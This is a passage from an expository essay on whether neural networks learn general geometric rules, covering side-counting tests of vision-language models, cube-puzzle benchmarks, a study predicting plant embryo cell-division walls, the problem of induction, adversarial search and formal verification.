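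Rudman and colleagues conclude that the models recalled the number of sides associated with a familiar shape instead of counting. One of their experiments supports part of this conclusion. They put a random letter on each side of a heptagon, and telling GPT-4o to use the letters in its reasoning raised its accuracy from 7% to 93%. Accuracy had been 22% on heptagons without letters, so some of the gain only offset the confusion that the letters caused. The model could evidently count seven things once it could tell them apart. But it no longer had to find the sides, since reading and counting the letters gives the same answer.

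These models date from early 2025, and later ones are far more capable, so the zeros don't show a limit of the technology. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, studied a similar weakness in newer models, using better-controlled labels. Each scene contained many outlined shapes, and the models had to count those of one class, such as triangles. The researchers note that a model may recognise individual triangles when asked about them separately and still miscount them. They then showed each scene again with a number on every shape, whatever its class, so that the numbers didn't reveal the answer. Accuracy still rose by 6 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the model. So some errors came from losing track of which shapes the model had already counted, rather than from failing to recognise them.

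### What counts as unseen when the training data are unknown?

Outsiders can't see the training data for most commercial models, unlike the data for the cell-division networks. They therefore can't calculate a train-test gap or look for the training shape closest to a test shape, and instead have to argue that the test shapes are new.

The same problem affects parts of the research on sameness. Tartaglini and colleagues kept their test objects out of fine-tuning, but CLIP's 400 million pretraining images could have included handwritten characters and photographs of the same objects. Squiggles are safer because a program draws each one at random, so an exact copy is very unlikely to exist. But the pretraining images may still have included other closed, wobbly outlines, and nobody can tell how many without access to the data.

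Making up a new kind of shape, as Rudman and colleagues did, gives better grounds for thinking the shape is new to the network, but it also tends to make the shape harder. The arrow on a plus sign is unfamiliar, and it also has 15 sides, compared with 12 for the plus sign alone. Matched variants can separate novelty from difficulty. These are pairs of items that differ in familiarity but are alike in everything else that should affect difficulty. The difference in accuracy between the familiar and unfamiliar items then partly replaces the train-test gap.

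*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) uses variants of this kind. In three of its counting questions, the model has to count an animal's legs, circles, or "target shapes". It can answer the first from general knowledge about animals, without looking closely at the picture, but it has nothing to recall for the third.

A test of side counting can pair a plus sign with an unfamiliar shape made from it. Suppose the plus sign is a central square with a square arm on each side. Sliding the top arm half its width to the right gives a lopsided cross that few people will ever have drawn. The cross has the same area and perimeter as the plus sign, and it still has 12 sides and only right-angled corners. If a model counts the sides of plus signs correctly but fails on lopsided crosses, the difference must come mostly from familiarity.

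Success on both shapes would be harder to interpret, because a model could mistake the lopsided cross for a plus sign and answer 12 from memory. Sliding the arm by its full width makes a third shape that avoids this problem. The arm's outer edge then lines up with the end of the right arm, which removes two corners and leaves 10 sides. A model that counts the sides should get all three shapes right, but one that recalls the answer for "cross" should get the third wrong.

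Such a test can become less informative once researchers publish their shapes, because developers may include them in later training data, by accident or on purpose. If a model released in 2027 counted the sides of the original merged polygons perfectly, that would be weak evidence of a general ability. Publishing the program that draws the shapes is therefore more useful than publishing a fixed set of pictures, although a developer could also train on the program's output, which would make the test a within-family one.

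Researchers should also check that people can do the task, because a question that every model gets wrong may be a bad question. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 short visual questions, is built on the principle that people's ability to answer must be established separately from how models perform. The paper filtered out ambiguous questions, checked that the picture contains the evidence for each answer, and still found consistent weaknesses in current models.

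### Newer puzzles and newer models

*PolyComp* (Patel, 2026) tested models on solids built from equal cubes. Each problem shows a target solid from two angles and four pairs of smaller pieces, and the model must choose the pair that can form the target. A program generates the solids and makes the wrong options by moving a cube or replacing a piece with its mirror image. It then tries all 24 rotations of each piece to confirm that exactly one option works. Patel tested the models in July 2026 and published the problems in August, so the problems are unlikely to have been in the models' training data.

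Each model answered 120 problems in three layouts. Guessing would give 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.0%, Claude Fable 5 scored 39.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 27.5%. The averages conceal large differences between four families of solids. (The figures for the toy-like solids follow from the totals.)

| Family | Problems | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks split in two | 14 | 81.0% | 69.0% |
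| Joints like those in carpentry | 17 | 74.5% | 56.9% |
| Toy-like solids | 24 | about 57% | about 39% |
| Rectangular loops | 65 | 34.4% | 28.7% |

A model that could reliably turn the pieces and check whether they fill the target would do well on all four families, since this procedure solves every problem. Patel suggests that the split blocks and joints may be easier because they start out as plain rectangular solids. A model can reject a wrong option because a cube sticks out or a corner is missing, without putting the pieces together. Patel could test whether models use this shortcut by generating wrong options that fit within the block's outline.

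The scores don't show how well these models do on block puzzles in general, because Patel chose problems that were hard for an earlier model, GPT-5.5. It had got 100 of the 120 problems wrong, and the other 20 were the ones it had taken longest to solve. If the problems GPT-5.5 solved belonged mostly to one or two families, the selection could also have widened the differences in the table. Patel describes some of the problems as quite challenging but didn't measure how well people do on them.

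Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, look at a different kind of unevenness, using questions that are easy for people. One picture shows coffee mugs, and the question is how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The exam is a large set of matched variants, with 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has a newly written question and three variations, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes as changes to the wording, objects or layout.

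The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. The highest score was 92.4%, which Faisal attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text.

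A fall of this size can happen even if the models did no worse on the variants than on the original questions. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries, so the exam contains more questions that models get wrong than a set of everyday questions would.

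The same five models scored 100% when one success among several attempts was enough, so they could find the right answer in every family but didn't find it every time. A trained cell-division UNet gives the same wall whenever it receives the same image, so one answer per shape is enough. But a language model usually picks its words partly at random, and can count the mugs correctly in one reply and wrongly in the next. Before concluding that such a model fails on a new shape, a researcher should ask it the question several times for that shape and equally often for a familiar one.

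## Does a network's success show that nature follows a rule?

In the cell-division study, Durrmeyer and colleagues use the network to test whether a geometric rule exists. They care more about whether it can predict the walls at all than about the walls it predicts, because they take success on unseen cells as evidence of such a rule.

The argument relies on a 1989 theorem by Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, which shows that neural networks can approximate a very wide class of functions. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them from a few hundred cells. In the inside-outside task, training often failed to find weights that researchers had already worked out by hand. A network's failure to learn a rule is therefore poor evidence that nature doesn't follow one.

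A network's success shows that a cell's shape carries information about its wall, but there could be several reasons for that. In a young embryo, each type of cell has a typical shape and a typical way of dividing, so a network might use the shape only to recognise the type.

### From soap films to the cell's centre

By the end of the nineteenth century, biologists had proposed at least five rules for where cells divide, according to the history by Besson and Dumais. The two best known for plants were Sachs's rule, that new walls meet old ones at right angles, and the smallest-area rule. Errera's original comparison with a soap film allowed more positions than the smallest-area rule, because a soap film can settle wherever small movements would enlarge it, even if a smaller film is possible elsewhere in the cell. This difference received less attention after D'Arcy Thompson's *On Growth and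 Form* (1917), which introduced the soap film but used the smallest area to calculate a wall's position.

Biologists then largely neglected these rules for a century, partly because cells of the same shape in the same tissue often divide differently, which seemed to refute any rule based on shape.

Besson and Dumais (2011), in *Universal rule for the symmetric division of plant cells*, made those exceptions part of the rule. They studied sheets of cells, where the area of a wall reduces to its length. For each cell they computed the possible soap-film walls that would divide it equally, then checked which one the cell had used. If the two shortest have lengths *l*₁ and *l*₂ and the cell has area *A*, the relative difference is

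δ = (*l*₂ − *l*₁) / √*A*,

and the probability that the cell picks the shorter of the two is

1 / (1 + exp(−20.6 δ)).

This gives 50% when the walls are equally long, 74% when δ is 0.05 and 98% when δ is 0.2. The constant 20.6 fitted green algae, a fern and flowering plants. Dividing by √*A* gives large and small cells of the same shape the same odds. In the five samples, 66% to 91% of cells used the shortest wall.

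If this rule is right, no method that uses only a cell's shape can choose correctly between the two walls more than 74% of the time when δ is 0.05. A network could therefore predict such cells badly even though they follow a precise geometric rule.

Despite its title, the 2011 paper claims only that the rule holds for equal divisions without other influences. *Cell division plane orientation based on tensile stress in Arabidopsis thaliana* tested the rule on the growing tip of the shoot. It worked well in the centre but failed in the saddle-shaped region at the boundary.

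Many cell divisions in the plant embryo are unequal. Yoshida, Barbier de Reuille and colleagues (2014), in *Genetic control of plant development by overriding a geometric division rule*, found that in several early divisions, cells divided along the smallest wall that passes through their centre. Other divisions clearly deviated from this rule, and these always produced unequal daughter cells. Using mutants and targeted genetic changes, the researchers traced the deviations to the cells' response to auxin, a plant hormone. They concluded that a cell's shape determines how it divides by default, but that genes can override this.

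Moukhtar, Trubuil and colleagues (2019), in *Cell geometry determines symmetric and asymmetric division plane selection*, explained the same unequal divisions without a separate signal. At every stage they measured, the average distance from the wall to the mother cell's centre was below 1 micrometre, close to the resolution of their images. They also simulated many possible walls in each cell. The real wall matched the smallest simulated wall that passed through the centre, as the centroid rule requires.

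Curved walls succeeded here where the flat walls of the 2014 model had failed because they divide the volume more realistically. Each upper cell of an 8-cell embryo is roughly an eighth of a ball. A flat wall through the centre of such a cell, separating its inner tip from its outer surface, gives the inner daughter about 45% of the volume. A wall through the same point that curves parallel to the outer surface gives it 27%, close to the roughly 30% that real inner daughters get at this stage.

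Laruelle, Belcram and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale analysis and computer modeling reveal hidden regularities*, followed the embryo further. At the 16-cell stage, the centroid rule still predicted how the outer cells divided, but it failed for the inner cells of the lower half, known as 16BI. Few simulated walls matched the real ones in these cells, and those few were generally larger than other walls that passed just as close to the centre. Laruelle and colleagues suggest that auxin or mechanical forces might be responsible, but describe auxin's role as unclear. Durrmeyer and colleagues make their boldest claim about these 16BI cells.

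### What the networks predicted in embryo cells

The study's methods section gives a total of 375 divisions, but its counts for the nine cell types add up to 373. The number in each type's name is the number of cells in the embryo before the division. The letters stand for apical (upper) or basal (lower) and external or internal.

| Cell type | Divisions | Average size in voxels | Usual division | Does the centroid rule fit? |
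|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1C | 16 | 60,386 | Equal, lengthwise | Yes |
| 2C | 22 | 36,069 | Equal, at right angles to the first wall | Yes |
| 4C | 48 | 24,842 | Slightly unequal, crosswise | Yes |
| 8A | 40 | 19,350 | Unequal, parallel to the embryo's surface | Yes |
| 8B | 40 | 22,449 | Unequal, parallel to the surface | Yes |
| 16AE | 72 | 19,122 | Slightly unequal, at right angles to the surface, in three directions | Yes |
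| 16AI | 37 | 12,505 | Varies | In some cells |
| 16BE | 65 | 25,917 | Equal, at right angles to the surface | Yes |
| 16BI | 33 | 15,401 | Unequal, parallel to the surface | No |

Laruelle and colleagues inferred which cells were sisters from how the walls join. When a reviewer of the 2022 paper asked how they could do this reliably, they replied that only 28 of 4,285 divisions remained ambiguous, so wrong pairings are unlikely to have affected the results much.

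Durrmeyer and colleagues began with ten separate networks for each type, so that every cell could serve as a test cell once. Accuracy was highest for 16BE. Most 16AE predictions were also correct, while 16AI gave mixed results. The networks for 16BI predicted its walls correctly, although the centroid rule does not, and the researchers suggest that some other geometric principle may govern these cells. (Their checks on undivided cells make it unlikely that traces of the old wall explain this.)

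The 16BI networks' success is weak evidence for a geometric principle. Each network trained only on 16BI cells, nearly all of which divide in the same way, so it could do well by learning where the wall usually goes without learning why. To test how much of the accuracy this explains, a program could line up the training cells of one type, average their walls and place the average wall in each test cell. If the network did no better than this baseline, its accuracy would show only that 16BI cells divide consistently, which biologists already knew.

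The researchers then trained a single network on six types. They left out 1C, 16AE and 16AI, where several walls can be equally good or nearly so. The network was accurate on all six types in its test set, including 16BI. Durrmeyer and colleagues conclude that a shared principle could underlie these patterns, and that it could be more general than the centroid rule.

The test set was probably small. The six types have 248 divisions, so the study's usual split would leave about 25 for testing, including only about three 16BI cells. By the formula given earlier for tests without failures, three successes out of three are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63%. The separate networks had shown that 16BI walls are predictable, but these few cells are the main evidence that one network can predict them along with those of the other types.

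Even with a large test set, the network could succeed by identifying each cell's type and reproducing that type's usual wall. It could tell the types apart by shape and size. Moukhtar and colleagues could separate upper from lower cells and inner from outer cells using measurements of their shape, and the average 2C cell has more than twice the volume of the average 16BI cell. For six types, the network would need only six typical walls, each adjusted to fit the cell.

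The best evidence against this explanation comes from 16AE, which was not in the training data. These outer cells are roughly triangular prisms, and each wall separates one corner of the triangle from the other two. The single network predicted these walls about as accurately as the networks trained on 16AE alone. It can't have recalled a typical 16AE wall, and one typical wall would not have been enough. In a prism with an equilateral base, a flat wall that halves the cell but separates the wrong corner scores only about 66%, so the network had to respond to each cell's proportions to score well on most cells.

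The network seems to have learned something that applies to several types. But 16AE cells obey the centroid rule, as do five of the six types in the training data. The network's success with 16AE cells therefore supports a principle like the centroid rule, though it provides little evidence about whether the same principle also covers 16BI.

### Leaving out the exception

If one principle covers all six types, a network trained on five of them might be able to predict the sixth, 16BI. Durrmeyer and colleagues trained such a network. It did well on the five types in its training data and on most 16AE cells, but its predictions for 16BI were wrong. This surprised the researchers because 8B cells, like 16BI cells, are triangular prisms that divide unequally and parallel to the surface.

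They suspected that size was the problem, since 16BI cells are the smallest of the six types on average. They rescaled every cell to a volume of about 23,320 voxels, which makes an average 16BI cell about 15% larger in each direction, and trained another network. Accuracy on 16BI improved significantly. But the volumes of the predicted daughters were still wrong. The smaller daughter's share of the volume was close to that in 8A and 8B cells rather than that in real 16BI divisions.

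Durrmeyer and colleagues say that their results "strongly suggest" a common geometrical principle. They treat the wrong volumes as another mismatch between the training and test data, one that rescaling can't remove. But unlike a cell's size, which is part of the input, the daughters' volumes are part of what the network has to predict. Any rule that determines where the wall goes also determines how the volume is split, so a network that had learned a rule covering 16BI should have got the split right.

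A simpler explanation for the result after rescaling is that the network recognizes cell types. Once all cells have the same volume, a 16BI cell looks much like an 8B cell. A network that treated the 16BI cell as an 8B cell would draw a wall in roughly the right direction but divide the volume as in an 8B cell. That fits both the higher accuracy and the wrong volumes. If the smaller daughter should have 40% of the volume and the network gives it 30%, as few as 10% of the voxels are mislabeled, so accuracy can still reach 90%.

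The failure before rescaling is harder to explain. 16BI cells are closest in size to 8A and 8B cells, which both divide parallel to the surface, so a network that reproduced either type's wall should have predicted roughly the right direction. 16BI cells also fall within the range of sizes in the training data. If sizes within each type follow a bell curve, about one in five 8A cells and one in nine 8B cells are smaller than the average 16BI cell.

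Perhaps the first network had learned the centroid rule, which fits all five types in its training data. It would then have failed on 16BI because real 16BI cells don't follow that rule. The researchers could check this without new training by comparing the wrong predictions with the walls the centroid rule gives. But this explanation doesn't easily account for the improvement after rescaling. Enlarging a cell multiplies the area of every possible wall by the same factor, so the centroid rule picks the same wall at any size.

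Chance may also explain part of the improvement. The comparison appears to involve one network trained on cells of the original sizes and one trained on rescaled cells. Like the copies of BERT, the two could differ on unfamiliar cells by luck alone. Training ten networks under each condition would show how much of the improvement comes from size.

A more direct test would take the network trained on all six types at their original sizes and give it an 8B cell shrunk to the size of a 16BI cell, with its shape unchanged. Under the rules proposed by Errera, by Besson and Dumais, and by Moukhtar and colleagues, shrinking the cell would not move the wall. If the network switched to the volume split of a 16BI cell, it would be using size to tell the types apart. Real cells could also follow a rule that depends on size. If they do, unusually small 8B cells should divide more like 16BI cells, and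 researchers could check this in the existing data.

The 16BI test gives no good reason to believe that nature follows a common principle, because a network that treated 16BI as 8B would produce much the same result. Such a principle may still exist, and a network trained on five types may have too little information to find it.

### Cells from the same embryo

An 8-cell embryo has four 8A cells and four 8B cells, arranged around its axis like the segments of an orange. A 16-cell embryo likewise has four cells of each 16-cell type, so the 33 divisions of 16BI could come from as few as nine embryos. Cells from one embryo share its age, growth and microscope image. After the random rotations applied in training, four cells of the same type from one embryo may be nearly identical inputs to the network.

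Durrmeyer and colleagues say they divided the data into training, validation and test sets, but they don't mention keeping all the cells from an embryo in the same set. Suppose the 40 cells of a type come from ten embryos, four from each, and a random 80% of the cells go into training. For more than 99% of test cells, the training set would then include at least one cell of the same type from the same embryo. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test cells reaches the network during training. The test would measure accuracy on new cells from familiar embryos, and accuracy on new embryos could be lower.

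Leakage probably has little effect on how accurately the network predicts the wall's direction. In types such as 8B and 16BE, the direction hardly varies between embryos, so copying a cell from another embryo would work about as well as copying one from the same embryo. In 16AE, the direction varies even within one embryo, so a neighbour's wall is an unreliable guide. Leakage could matter more for details that cells of the same embryo might share, such as the exact volume split. It also makes the dataset seem larger than it is, since four similar cells provide less information than four cells from different embryos.

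The remedy is to assign whole embryos to the training, validation or test set. Leaving out all 16BI cells avoids the most direct leak, because the training data then contains no 16BI wall from any embryo.

### What would show that shape determines the wall?

"Cell division follows a geometric rule" combines three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that shape predicts division, meaning that knowing a cell's shape helps in guessing its wall. The study supports this for most of the cell types. A stronger test would use whole embryos left out of training and compare the network with the program that places the average wall of each type. If the network did better, that would show that shape carries information beyond the cell's type.

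Laruelle and colleagues have some evidence of this kind. When the wall in a 16AE cell lay towards the left or right, the cell tended to be shorter on that side. But they measured these lengths in mother cells reconstructed after division, so later growth could have contributed to the difference. Filming the cells and measuring their shape before they divide would rule out that explanation.

Good predictions can't establish that shape determines division, because something else, such as auxin, might control both the shape and the wall. Yoshida and colleagues found that unequal divisions in the embryo depend on the response to auxin, and Laruelle and colleagues note that auxin may work partly by changing the shape of cells. If so, these divisions could require auxin, as Yoshida and colleagues hold, and still be predictable from shape, as Moukhtar and colleagues hold.

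To test this claim, researchers would change a cell's shape, keep everything else the same and see whether the wall moves as predicted. Minc, Burgess and Chang came close in 2011 by placing fertilised sea urchin eggs in microscopic wells of different shapes, which altered how the eggs divided. Plant cells are harder to test this way because squeezing a cell with stiff walls also puts it under stress, which can itself change the direction of division.

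Researchers can also change something other than shape. *GRAS transcription factors regulate cell division planes in moss* compares normal moss with mutants in which certain gene-regulating proteins build up. The wall matched the smallest-area wall simulated for that cell in all six normal cells and in none of the four mutant cells. The simulation used each cell's own shape, so differences in shape between the groups can't easily explain the result. The samples are small, but they suggest that shape alone doesn't determine the wall in these cells. The other influences also vary between tissues. *Force-responsive symmetric cell divisions orient stomata along global tissue axes* reports that neither added auxin nor a drug that blocks its transport disrupted the direction of the divisions that form leaf pores.

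A cell's shape may determine where its new wall forms by determining where the nucleus sits. In the embryo, the nucleus is on average 0.68 micrometres from the cell's centre, so a wall through one usually passes close to the other. Moukhtar and colleagues therefore looked at seven leaf cells in which the nucleus had moved away from the centre. The walls in these cells fitted a rule that picks the shortest wall through the nucleus. A network that sees only the outline of such a cell has no direct information about where the nucleus is. A good test would be to move the nucleus of an embryo cell without changing the cell's shape. If the wall moved too, shape would determine the wall's position only when it also determined the position of the nucleus.

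The most ambitious claim is that one rule covers all the cells. To support it, researchers could leave out each cell type in turn and test whether the network predicts both the wall's position and the daughter cells' volumes. They would need to repeat the training with several random seeds and compare the network with one that treats the missing type as the most similar type in the training data. The network's success with 16AE is a good start, but the wrong volumes it predicted for 16BI are the main obstacle. Cells from leaves or from other species would make the test harder, because their types would not match those in the embryo.

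An explicit rule would be more useful than another accurate network, because anyone could apply it to a new cell without training a network. According to *Thesis defense*, an announcement from IJPB, the plant-science institute where the researchers work, Durrmeyer also tried neural cellular automata in the doctoral thesis. These are the kind of network that solved the large mazes, and the aim was to extract a division rule that people could understand.

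Even if an explicit rule reproduces every observed wall, a different rule may reproduce them too. Kamamoto and Fujimoto (2026), in *3D geometry and mechanics of a single apical stem cell*, modelled the single stem cell at the growing tip of mosses and ferns, which turns its direction of division by 120° each time. In one model, choosing the wall of least area was enough to produce this pattern. In another, which included mechanical forces, a rule based on the greatest tension made the pattern more robust to random fluctuations. To find out which rule real cells follow, an experimenter would have to change the tension in a cell so that the two rules predict different walls.

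## Can any finite test show that a learned rule is universal?

A test covers only some shapes, so a network that gets all of them right could still fail on another. A single clear failure is enough to refute the claim that the network follows the rule for every shape. A failure is clear if the rule allows only one answer for the shape and the error doesn't come from something outside the rule, such as the numbering of the daughter cells.

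A test of the inside-outside task can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible curves. Villalobos and colleagues calculated a lower limit on the number of curves by taking published counts of closed loops on small grids of points and enlarging each loop into a valid curve. They found at least 1.2 × 10⁴⁷ curves in an image 31 pixels wide, and 6.7 × 10¹⁶² in one 55 pixels wide. A computer that had checked a billion curves a second since the Big Bang would have covered less than one in 10²⁰ of the curves in the smaller image. Random sampling can put a limit on the failure rate, as described earlier, but even a rate of one in a billion would leave at least 10³⁸ failures in that image size.

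### Green emeralds and "grue" emeralds

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies any conclusion about cases that nobody has observed. According to *The Problem of Induction* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he rejected both kinds of argument he considered. A strict proof yields the wrong kind of conclusion, and an argument from experience is circular because it assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.

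The philosopher Nelson Goodman later pointed out that the same observations can support conflicting predictions. Broadview Press' *Sceptical Doubts and Puzzles* (2011) explains this with "grue", a word Goodman invented. Something is grue if it is green and the date is before, say, 1 January 2050, or if it is blue and the date is later. Every emerald seen so far has been green, and therefore also grue. These observations support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second implies that emeralds will be blue after that date.

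Errera's rule has versions like this too. One puts the smallest halving wall in any cell of up to 120,000 voxels and a lengthwise wall in any larger cell. None of the computer-generated cells in the study by Durrmeyer and colleagues was meant to be larger than that, so this version gives the same walls as Errera's rule for all of them.

Most people feel that something is wrong with "grue". Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, considers whether the problem is that it refers to a time, how it has to be defined, or that the property is unnatural. But a researcher can't dismiss a rule just because it seems unnatural to a person, since it may be natural for a network. For example, a size limit looks artificial in a division rule, but the cell-division network has one, set by its 140-voxel window.

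### Searching for the worst case

A researcher can search for a failure rather than rely on a random sample to contain one. An evolutionary search starts from a shape the network gets right, makes small random changes to it, keeps the versions with the lowest scores, and repeats the process on those. For a cuboid, the changes would be to its elongation, flatness, volume and orientation.

In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) used such a search on networks trained to tell which of two separate regions a point came from, in a space with 20, 100 or 500 dimensions. The networks were right on more than 99% of random new points. Unless the training set was extremely large, the search still found an error close to almost every point a network had got right, and these errors lay inside the regions the training points came from. Preventing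 this took almost a hundred times as many training points in 100 dimensions as in 20, and in 500 dimensions ten million points weren't enough.

This is possible because most points in a space with many dimensions lie close to an edge. If a point has 100 coordinates, each drawn at random between 0 and 1, there is an 87% chance that at least one is within 0.01 of 0 or 1. For a single coordinate, the chance is 2%. A network that puts the boundary between two classes slightly in the wrong place can therefore classify nearly all points correctly and still make errors near most of them. The effect should be much weaker for cuboids, which take only a few numbers to describe.

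The random seed mattered here as well. Madan and colleagues took a 20-dimensional network on which the search had performed poorly and trained new versions of it. The search found nearby errors for only 8% of points when they drew new training data, but for 99% when they used new starting weights.

They also searched for failures in rendered pictures of 3D objects. In over 71% of cases, they found a change in the camera's position that made a network misclassify an object it had recognised. The average change was only 1.83%. This is less surprising than the result for points, since the networks recognised only 58% to 82% of familiar objects in ordinary new pictures.

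In cell division, a search for the lowest accuracy would first find the ambiguous near-cubes, so the researcher should exclude these or score each wall against the rule. The search works best if accuracy falls gradually as a shape gets closer to one where the network fails. If the network fails only in a very narrow range of angles, and accuracy doesn't drop on either side of it, the search may do no better than random sampling.

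Finding a failure doesn't show how common such failures are, and finding none doesn't prove that none exist. Researchers therefore need both a random sample to estimate the failure rate and a search for counterexamples.

### Building a symmetry into the network

Some properties don't need testing because the design of the network guarantees them. Random rotation in training left the cell-division network slightly sensitive to orientation. A researcher could instead get exact agreement under quarter turns from any network, whatever its weights:

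1. Turn the cell into each of the 24 orientations that fit the voxel grid.
2. Run the network on all 24 images.
3. Turn each predicted wall back to the original orientation.
4. Choose the wall that agrees best with the other 23.

If someone turns the cell by 90° beforehand, the network receives the same 24 images in a different order, so the procedure chooses the same wall, turned by 90°, unless two walls tie. The procedure takes 24 times as much computation, and the guarantee doesn't extend to other angles. A cell turned by 10° covers a slightly different set of voxels, so the network receives a new image.

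Other designs build the symmetry into each layer. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, note that these designs require the researcher to know the symmetry in advance. They also review work on random rotation and similar methods, including one study which found that a network trained this way may not agree with the symmetry outside the kind of data used in training. More recent theory shows that the agreement can hold everywhere for the average of many networks, if the training data contain every transformed version of every example.

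Perin and Deny tested whether a network can learn a symmetry from some classes and apply it to another. They rotated images of handwritten digits to eight evenly spaced angles and trained networks on all of them, but left out the upright images of one digit, such as 5. A network that had learned that rotation doesn't change a digit should have recognised an upright 5. Three common designs did almost as well on ordinary new images as on the training images, but much worse on the missing pose. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help.

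Accuracy on the missing pose improved when the training images included more angles. Perin and Deny explain this with a theory of extremely wide networks, which classify an input by comparing it with training examples. Such a network recognises the upright 5 if that image is more similar to slightly tilted 5s than to other upright digits. Adding angles brings the nearest tilted 5 closer to the upright one. The network can then succeed by filling a small gap between examples, without having learned anything general about rotation.

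Good results at many angles for familiar shapes are therefore weak evidence that a network will cope with a new kind of shape at every angle. This doesn't mean that random rotation failed in the cell-division study, because Durrmeyer and colleagues rotated every kind of shape.

Building in the wrong symmetry can make a task impossible. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, trained small networks to match images of two objects with captions saying which was on the left. The networks learned to give more attention to objects on one side. When the researchers removed the part of the computation responsible for this, the networks could barely tell left from right. A network with built-in mirror symmetry would have the same problem. If plant cells placed their walls according to a signal from outside the cell, a network whose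 predicted wall always rotated with the cell could not learn where the walls go.

A network can have the right symmetry and still give wrong answers. For example, a network that always cuts a brick lengthwise treats all orientations alike but breaks Errera's rule at every one. But an exact symmetry does reduce the testing needed, because a result at one orientation holds for every orientation the symmetry covers.

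### Proving a property for a whole range of shapes

Formal verification can cover infinitely many shapes at once. A program calculates limits on a network's output for a whole range of inputs, instead of running the network on one input.

Suppose, for example, that a network receives only the elongation *e* of a rectangle, which is its length divided by its width. Its two units compute 2*e* − 1 and *e*, and its output is the first minus the second. (Both units replace negative values with zero, but neither value is negative here.) If the output is positive, the network puts the wall across the long side, which is correct for any *e* above 1.

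The simplest method, interval bounds, records only the lowest and highest possible values of each unit. The lowest possible output is then the lowest value of the first unit minus the highest value of the second.

| Elongation | First unit | Second unit | Bounds on the output | True range of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 3 | 1.4 to 5 | 1.2 to 3 | −1.6 to 3.8 | 0.2 to 2 |
| 1.2 to 2.1 | 1.4 to 3.2 | 1.2 to 2.1 | −0.7 to 2 | 0.2 to 1.1 |
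| 1.2 to 1.3 | 1.4 to 1.6 | 1.2 to 1.3 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

The bounds for the full range include negative values, so they prove nothing. They are too wide because the method ignores that both units depend on the same *e* and so can't be at opposite ends of their ranges together. Splitting the range into 18 pieces, each 0.1 wide, makes the lower bound positive in every piece, which proves that the network is right for every elongation from 1.2 to 3. The pieces would have to get narrower as *e* approached 1. At exactly 1 no proof is possible, because the rectangle is a square and both walls are equally good.

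*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) applies this method to images, where the range might be all rotations between two angles. Interval bounds are so quick to compute that the range can be split into very many pieces. Linear bounds are more precise because they preserve how each value depends on the angle. In the rectangle example, using linear bounds would simplify the output to *e* − 1 and prove the result without splitting.

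Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, compute linear bounds for each pixel of a rotating image. Their program samples a few angles and finds a straight line that lies below the pixel's brightness at all of them. The brightness could dip below the line between samples, so the program calculates how fast the brightness can change and lowers the line by a safe margin. It finds an upper line in the same way, then calculates what the network could output for any image whose pixels all lie between their lines.

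With pieces 1° wide, they proved that a network classifies 98 of 100 handwritten digits correctly at every rotation up to 30° either way. With pieces 6° wide, they could prove this for only 86. They also proved it for 65% of small colour photographs with rotations up to 10°, and for 18% of images in a harder set with more classes with rotations up to 5°.

Camera movements are even harder to verify. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) could verify 76% of handwritten digits when the camera turned sideways by up to 1°, 25% at up to 5°, and none at up to 10°. The network may still classify an unverified image correctly, because the bounds may be too wide to prove that it does.

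All these proofs start from an image with a known label and show that the network's answer stays the same as the image changes, so they don't cover a new handwritten digit. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) verified a network for a whole family of images. The network estimated a camera's sideways position and viewing angle from a 32-by-32 picture of a simple road. Since these two numbers determine the picture completely, Yang and Rinard could divide all possible combinations into 960,000 small tiles. For each tile, they knew the range of right answers and calculated the range of possible outputs, which gave a limit on the error.

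They proved that the network's error in the angle is at most 7.13° for every camera position in the family. The largest error they found by sampling was 4.08°, so the true maximum is between the two. The calculation took about 15 hours on 40 processors.

The same approach suits cuboids, because the correct wall is known for each one. The proof would have to allow a small tolerance, since voxels next to the wall change sides within a tile. The main obstacle is the number of tiles. A cuboid has six parameters (elongation, flatness, volume and three angles), so 100 steps for each would give 10¹² tiles. Checking them would take about 1,800 years at Yang and Rinard's speed, and the cell-division network is much larger than theirs. If an exact built-in symmetry removed the need to vary the three angles, a million tiles would be left, which would take about 16 hours at the same speed.

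Embryo cells are harder to describe with a few numbers. *Generate and Verify* (2020) offers a possible way around this by training a second network to turn a few numbers into images, then verifying both networks together. If a proof fails, the method generally gives an example that the first network gets wrong. But a successful proof would cover only the cells that the second network can generate, which might not include all real cells.

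For some networks, a finite test can prove that the learned rule works on shapes of any size. The colouring method solves the inside-outside task for every curve, and each of its steps has only 64 possible cases. If a researcher checks that a trained network handles all 64 correctly, and rounds its output to "marked" or "unmarked" after every step, the network carries out the colouring method exactly. It will then correctly label every curve in an image of any size if it runs for long enough. This works because the network only repeats one small step, and there is already a proof that repeating that step solves the task.

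### When a few shapes are enough

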